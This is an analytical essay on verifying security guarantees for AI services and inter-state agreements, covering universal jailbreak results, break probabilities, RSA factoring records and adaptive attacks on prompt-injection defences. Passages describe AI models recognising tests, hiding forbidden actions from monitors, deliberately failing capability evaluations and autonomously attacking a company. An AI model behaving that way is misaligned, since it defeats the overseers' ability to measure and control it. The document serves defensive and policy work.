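AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. An attack that defeats these safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The table adds later results, including some from the nonprofit FAR.AI, which published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026.

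| Tester and system | Universal jailbreak found? | Effort or cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, first of two models compared | Yes | 10 minutes of expert time |
| AISI, model released six months later | Yes | More than 7 hours of expert time |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 6 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 before release | Yes, in every round | A few hours in some cases |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | Yes | $58 |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Less than $300 |
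| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No | None found below about $14,000 |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 result from the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's own safety report.

The first two rows support the optimistic view, since the later model took about 40 times as much work to break. But both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend especially well, and AISI found much less progress in other areas. The six hours for GPT-5.5 were spent on requests about hacking, so they are not evidence that safeguards became weaker between the two tests. Measuring improvement properly would require the same testers to attack successive versions of one system with the same kinds of request.

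Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences.

Even a quick repair has to be tested before a verifier can rely on it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A customer therefore knows that one attack succeeded and that the company responded, but not whether a similar attack would still succeed.

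### The chance of five years without a break

Suppose two states want to rely on one type of hardware for a five-year agreement, and researchers have broken it n times in the past T years. If breaks happen at random at a steady rate of n/T a year, the chance of none in the next five years is e^(−5n/T). For hardware that nobody has broken, this formula gives 100%, which is clearly too high. A more cautious estimate averages over all the rates that could have produced the same record. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance is

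(T / (T + 5))^(n + 1).

| Breaks in the past ten years | Simple estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 | 61% | 44% |
| 2 | 37% | 30% |
| 5 | 8% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Secure enclaves have been on ordinary processors for about 11 years. Nine of the main breaks in that time, from Foreshadow to Mior, give a cautious estimate of about 2%. Four of the nine used a device on the memory connection to exploit similar weaknesses in memory encryption. If those four count as one discovery, the estimate rises to 7%. It would be higher still for any single processor model, because none was vulnerable to all nine.

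A good record may only mean that few people have looked for flaws. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. For a device that had gone 15 years without a known break, the formula would have given a 75% chance of another five.

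AI could make the amount of searching grow much faster than it has in the past. According to The Decoder, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system as of May 2026. By December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

If searching doubled every year, the next five years would bring as much searching as 45 years at today's rate. Hardware with one break in the past ten years would then have about a 3% chance of surviving the agreement, instead of 44%. Repairs could offset much of this, except for flaws in silicon, which nobody can repair. In the example with 60 flaws, each doubling of the total amount of searching finds about three more, so if the total doubled every year, breaks would hold steady at about three a year.

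The published record of breaks is also incomplete. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a rival's equipment has good reason to keep it secret, as Anderson points out.

A protection that will almost certainly break can still be useful if repairs are quick. If it breaks once a year and each repair takes a month, it is publicly known to be broken about 8% of the time. If attackers typically find each flaw six months before it becomes public, they know of an unrepaired flaw about 58% of the time.

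### Stating what a break would cost

Every large system has flaws, so a promise that nobody can break a system is worth little. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that skilled practitioners think more like economists, rather than dividing systems into secure and insecure. The hospital could likewise compare the cost of a break with what the provider would gain from it. If serving a cheaper model would save the provider $500,000 a year, a protection that costs $1,000 to defeat is a poor deterrent.

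The cost figure has to be tied to a type of attacker. FAR.AI estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, for an attacker using its automated toolkit, and calls the result "not a certificate of safety". AISI's experts broke pre-release versions of GPT-5.6, sometimes within hours. At $200 an hour, ten hours of such work would cost $2,000. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a contract that quoted only the $14,000 would overstate the protection against experts.

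Breaking a system again also takes much less effort than breaking it the first time. AISI's 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public. The guarantee should therefore include separate figures for the effort needed to discover a new break and to copy a published one.

Companies can also learn the cost of finding a break from bounty programmes, which reward people who report breaks. Schechter had earlier proposed a market in undiscovered flaws, where the price of a flaw would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find it. A provider could get a similar estimate by raising its reward until someone claims it. However, some people who find a break may use it or sell it elsewhere instead.

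### Expiry dates based on search effort

An estimate of what it takes to break a system becomes outdated as attackers improve, so the guarantee needs an expiry date. A date based on how much searching is expected would be easier to justify than a fixed period like the five years of a FIPS 140 certificate. In the 60-flaw example, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing has about a one in five chance of failing in the next 500 hours of searching. Attackers who search for a total of 50 hours a week would reach 500 hours in ten weeks, but if they ran AI agents for a total of 500 hours a day, they would reach it in one day.

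The provider can extend the guarantee by continuing to search for flaws itself. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said it would continue the search after release. To use this as evidence, a verifier would need to know how many flaws the search found each month and how much computing it used, because a fall in the number of flaws would be encouraging only if the computing had not fallen too.

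### Agreeing beforehand what follows a break

When a safety problem arises and nobody has agreed on a procedure, customers can lose the whole service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol.

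A hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement that night. Its contract could name a second model that the laboratory has already tested and specify who can order the switch. It could also set deadlines for the provider to report a break, limit the harm and install a repair. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. The laboratory should repeat that last test itself and look for similar attacks, since a repair may block only the reported one.

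Until the repair is ready, the hospital could have pharmacists check every dose. States could take more random samples or interview more staff. These measures have to be affordable, because breaks may be frequent.

### Checks that don't fail together

The agreement will survive a break more easily if its other checks still work. Suppose each of the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has a 30% chance of going five years unbroken. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one goes unbroken is 66% with three layers and 88% with all six.

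If all six rely on the same chipmaker's keys, the probability falls back to about 30%, because one theft could defeat them all. Shared dependence can be hard to notice. In TEE.fail, for example, breaking the processor's enclave was enough to defeat the GPU's attestation too. The parties should therefore list the keys, suppliers and software each check needs, and look for anything that appears on every list.

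### A break is not a violation

A break shows only that cheating was possible. Suppose 100 operators use the same processor in their data centres, and researchers publish a way to forge its attestations. If only one operator has been cheating, treating the break as a violation would mean accusing 99 honest operators too.

Such a rule would also discourage the work that makes protections stronger. A provider penalized for every break has a reason to hide the ones it finds and to keep outside researchers away. Fewer people would look for flaws, and fewer breaks would be published, even though the protection was no stronger. In an agreement between states, a government could even publish a break in its rival's equipment as an excuse to leave.

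It makes more sense to penalise what a party does after a break. The agreement could count concealing a break, missing a repair deadline or refusing a new test as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation, so that the verifier would not have to prove what the party was hiding.

The verifier still has to find out whether anyone exploited the break. It can't rely on old attestations, because a cheat may have known about the flaw for years. It needs records that the flaw could not have affected, such as saved answers that a laboratory can replay through its own copy of the model. The provider and the hospital have to start saving those answers before anyone finds the break.

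## Attackers nobody listed at release

Rules for handling a break work best against attackers the parties expected. Engineers design every check against a threat model, which can be wrong from the start or become wrong later because customers use the product in new ways or attackers improve.

### A $25,000 requirement and a paperclip

In 2008 many British shops took card payments with PIN-entry devices that had passed a Visa security evaluation. To pass, a device had to meet one of four requirements: defeating its tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000, or adding a bug to steal PINs had to set off an alarm, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) showed that two of the most common devices met none of the four requirements.

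One of these, the Ingenico i3300, had a switch that detected opening and a mesh of wires that detected drilling. But anyone could open the compartment at the back, which was for optional expansion cards. A bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the compartment wall could reach the line that carried data between the customer's card and the device. The PIN travelled along this line unencrypted, together with enough card data to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card. The team tapped a device in a London shop and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm. They had bought their test devices online for less than $20 each.

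The device's threat model included this attack, but the estimated cost was far too high. The protection profile required the device to resist PIN taps, and a survey done mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico engineers, had described the same classes of weakness. Patel's claim that nobody had considered the attack is therefore only partly true.

An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the parts of a closely related product met or exceeded the industry's best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how each part fitted into the whole. The payment system's core specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and many decisions that affected security were in banks' confidential documents. British banks had also chosen cards that could not encrypt the PIN, which saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. The device therefore had to protect the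 line that carried the unencrypted PIN to the card, which may be impossible in a cheap, compact product.

### Secure enclaves in a new role

A threat model can suit a product's original use but not a later one. For example, makers of secure enclaves exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but a provider that uses an enclave to prove which model it runs may own the machine and be able to attack it physically.

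Other tools for protecting AI services could fail in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers in each field assume a different attacker. Those who study jailbreaks assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while those who study encrypted inference assume a provider that is curious about its customers' data. Those who study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read, assume that the user is harmless. A hospital could buy a tool from each field and still have no protection against a provider that lies about which model it is running.

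### Two factoring records in 16 days

Attackers can also become stronger while the product and its use stay the same. RSA keys are secure only while factoring them to recover their secret primes takes too much computation. Cryptographers measure progress on factoring with a public set of challenge numbers, and in September 2026 two people broke the record with the help of AI coding agents.

| Date | Size of number | Computing used |
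|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 829 bits | About 2,700 years on one processor core |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | About 13 years on one GPU |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | About 30 years on one GPU |

The 2020 computation used tens of thousands of machines and took a few months, according to Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition broke that record in about two weeks, with computing worth about $414,000. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reports that Lu used a known algorithm and the same free program as the 2020 team. AI agents helped him move the program's slowest steps to GPUs and tune them, and the largest step became about ten times cheaper. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, then announced a still larger result, obtained with Claude. It took ten days, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

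Both records came from better engineering of a known method. A threat model that assumed such an attack required a team of specialists would therefore have become outdated, even though the mathematics had not changed.

These records do not threaten the 2,048-bit keys in common use. By the standard formula for the method, factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. A 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would take only about 30 times as much. At Lu's prices, that would cost very roughly $30 million, which a government could afford. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking such keys.

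AI can also help find new attacks. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers used its Mythos Preview model to develop an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack halves the effective key size. Halving the key size of a scheme that should take 2^128 steps to break, for example, would reduce the work to 2^64 steps.

### When the system being checked is an attacker

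Unlike a firewall, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently, and an update can make it better at hacking. OpenAI's autonomous systems have already attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Standard lists of attackers can leave out the model itself. Zhou and colleagues call the model a potential weapon against its own operator, but none of their six classes of attacker is a model acting on its own. The classes cover users, people who plant content, eavesdroppers, providers and suppliers.

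An update to the model can weaken a check even if the check itself hasn't changed. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the current model's attempts to hide a forbidden action. If the next version is better at hiding and the monitor catches only 90%, ten times as many attempts will go undetected. The laboratory should retest the monitor after every significant model update, including updates meant only to improve medical answers.

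### Attacks the designers have not seen

A verifier can prepare for unlisted attackers by testing a defence with kinds of attack its designers have not seen. The blue team that searched chip images for unknown changes faced such a test, but its opponents had replaced cells at random instead of choosing look-alikes. The value of a test with unseen attacks depends on how inventive the examiner is.

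*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied new attacks to two published defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not forget it. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

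The defences did not become weaker between the two tests. A fixed test measures how often a prepared attack succeeds, but a real attacker can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 299 wordings would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker reads the defence's explanations or the agent's responses and refines the attack for each defence separately. If the defence raises alarms, an attack counts as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action before the first alarm. The study also covers an attacker who cannot query the target and must reuse pages that worked on another agent. A contract should specify which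 of these attackers a test represents, because a defence may stop one and not the other.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found several defences whose designers had not tested them against adaptive attacks, and some whose designers had used only a few of the known fixed attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It also argues that the defences that keep working use information an attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where each piece of text came from. The hospital's dose filter has a similar advantage because it checks the dose itself, however persuasively the model recommends it.

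Adaptive tests have limits too, because a failure to break a defence is evidence only about those testers and their budget.

### Safety cases that change after release

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before release and seldom revise it. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case for advanced AI, based on methods from self-driving cars. Software stores the argument as linked claims, each connected to its evidence. The developer chooses indicators that would undermine a claim and sets a threshold for each. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to review the claim and everything that depends on it. The software can find the affected parts of the argument, but people have to decide whether the argument still holds.

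Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but not whether the indicators would give enough warning about a real model.

Some rules now require reviews after release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's argument that the risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A yearly review is easy to enforce but may come months after a dangerous change. A review triggered by an event can come sooner, but someone has to recognise the event, and under the code that responsibility falls first on the company.

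A numerical threshold does not remove this problem. For example, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was too close to the company's threshold to show whether the company had crossed it. An agreement should therefore name someone other than the provider to take the measurement and specify what happens if the result is too close to call.

### A claim about attacks on a water plant

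Suppose a provider claims that its model gives no real help to an unskilled person who wants to take over a water plant's control system. If this is true, the provider doesn't need filters against such requests, because even a jailbroken model would be of little use. The provider and a regulator could agree on indicators for such a claim before release.

| Indicator | Threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
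| Score on a simulated plant attack, which an outside laboratory runs every two months | Half the score that would count as real help | The laboratory tells the regulator, and the provider has two months to add safeguards |
| Trial with unskilled volunteers | Volunteers with the model succeed significantly more often than those without it | The provider withdraws the claim and restricts the model the same day |
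| Live conversations | One confirmed case of real help | The provider's head of security blocks similar requests and reports to the regulator within 24 hours |
| Results elsewhere | A comparable model completes the simulated attack | The laboratory retests the provider's model within two weeks |

The trial with volunteers measures the claim most directly, but it is slow. If 10% of volunteers succeed without the model and 20% with it, the trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider could not repeat this for every update, so it has to rely on the simulated attack for early warning.

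The threshold for adding safeguards has to be low enough to leave time to add them. Hacking abilities can rise quickly, as results on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks showed in 2026. Suppose the model's score doubles every four months through updates and better tools, the laboratory tests it every two months, and safeguards take two months to add. If the model were just below the threshold at one test, its score would have doubled by the time safeguards were in place after the next, so the threshold can be no higher than half the dangerous level. A single update could also raise the score past both levels, so the laboratory should test major updates before release.

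The laboratory's score is also reliable only if the model is trying. A model that failed on purpose would make the claim look true, and it might give the volunteers little help too. Results from comparable models give some protection, because a model that fails where they succeed should be investigated.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the provider can no longer rely on the model's lack of ability and has to show instead that its safeguards prevent misuse. Crossing the threshold does not prove that the model is dangerous, but the provider now needs different evidence, such as how hard it is to find a jailbreak.

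The regulator should be able to order the restrictions if the provider does not act. In the case of the PIN-entry devices, the British banks' trade association disputed the researchers' assessment of the risk and refused to withdraw the devices. It represented the banks, which had approved the devices and would have faced the disruption of replacing them.

### Whether any system could pass

One objection to making verifiers allow for attackers that nobody has thought of is that a provider could never finish proving its system safe, so no system would pass. Singh's proof about attackers who wait for certification shows that this objection is sound against a promise to resist every possible attacker.

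The parties can make a narrower promise. They can list the attackers they exclude, watch for signs that an exclusion no longer holds, and agree beforehand on how to respond if one fails. Drimer and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a short public document that states which threats a system should withstand and how.

RSA comes close to this. Its users assume that nobody can factor a 2,048-bit key in practice, and factoring records show how far public attackers are from doing so. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger, quoted by SciTechDaily, said regular records are "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters and key size recommendations". Part of a response is also in place. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, lists both NIST's plan to discourage such keys from 2030 and disallow them from 2035, and a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses reported breaks.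 The September records therefore did not force anyone to replace 2,048-bit keys in a hurry.

Nobody was watching for such signs in the PIN-entry devices. Manufacturers had offered more than 200 types for sale in Europe, but Drimer and colleagues knew of no open evaluation before their own. They proposed that certification bodies pay $10,000 or $100,000 for each flaw that outsiders find, depending on the level of the evaluation. The rewards would lead more people to look for flaws, and a body that licensed careless laboratories would lose money.

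Some exclusions can fail without public sign. A state that learned to factor 2,048-bit keys would probably keep that secret. This matters most for agreements between states, where O'Gara and colleagues want chips to resist attackers that may include governments. If the parties can't observe whether an exclusion still holds, they should give it an expiry date or reduce what depends on it. The hospital, for example, can't test for every secret phrase that might make its model recommend a dangerous dose, but its dose filter can block that dose whatever the phrase.
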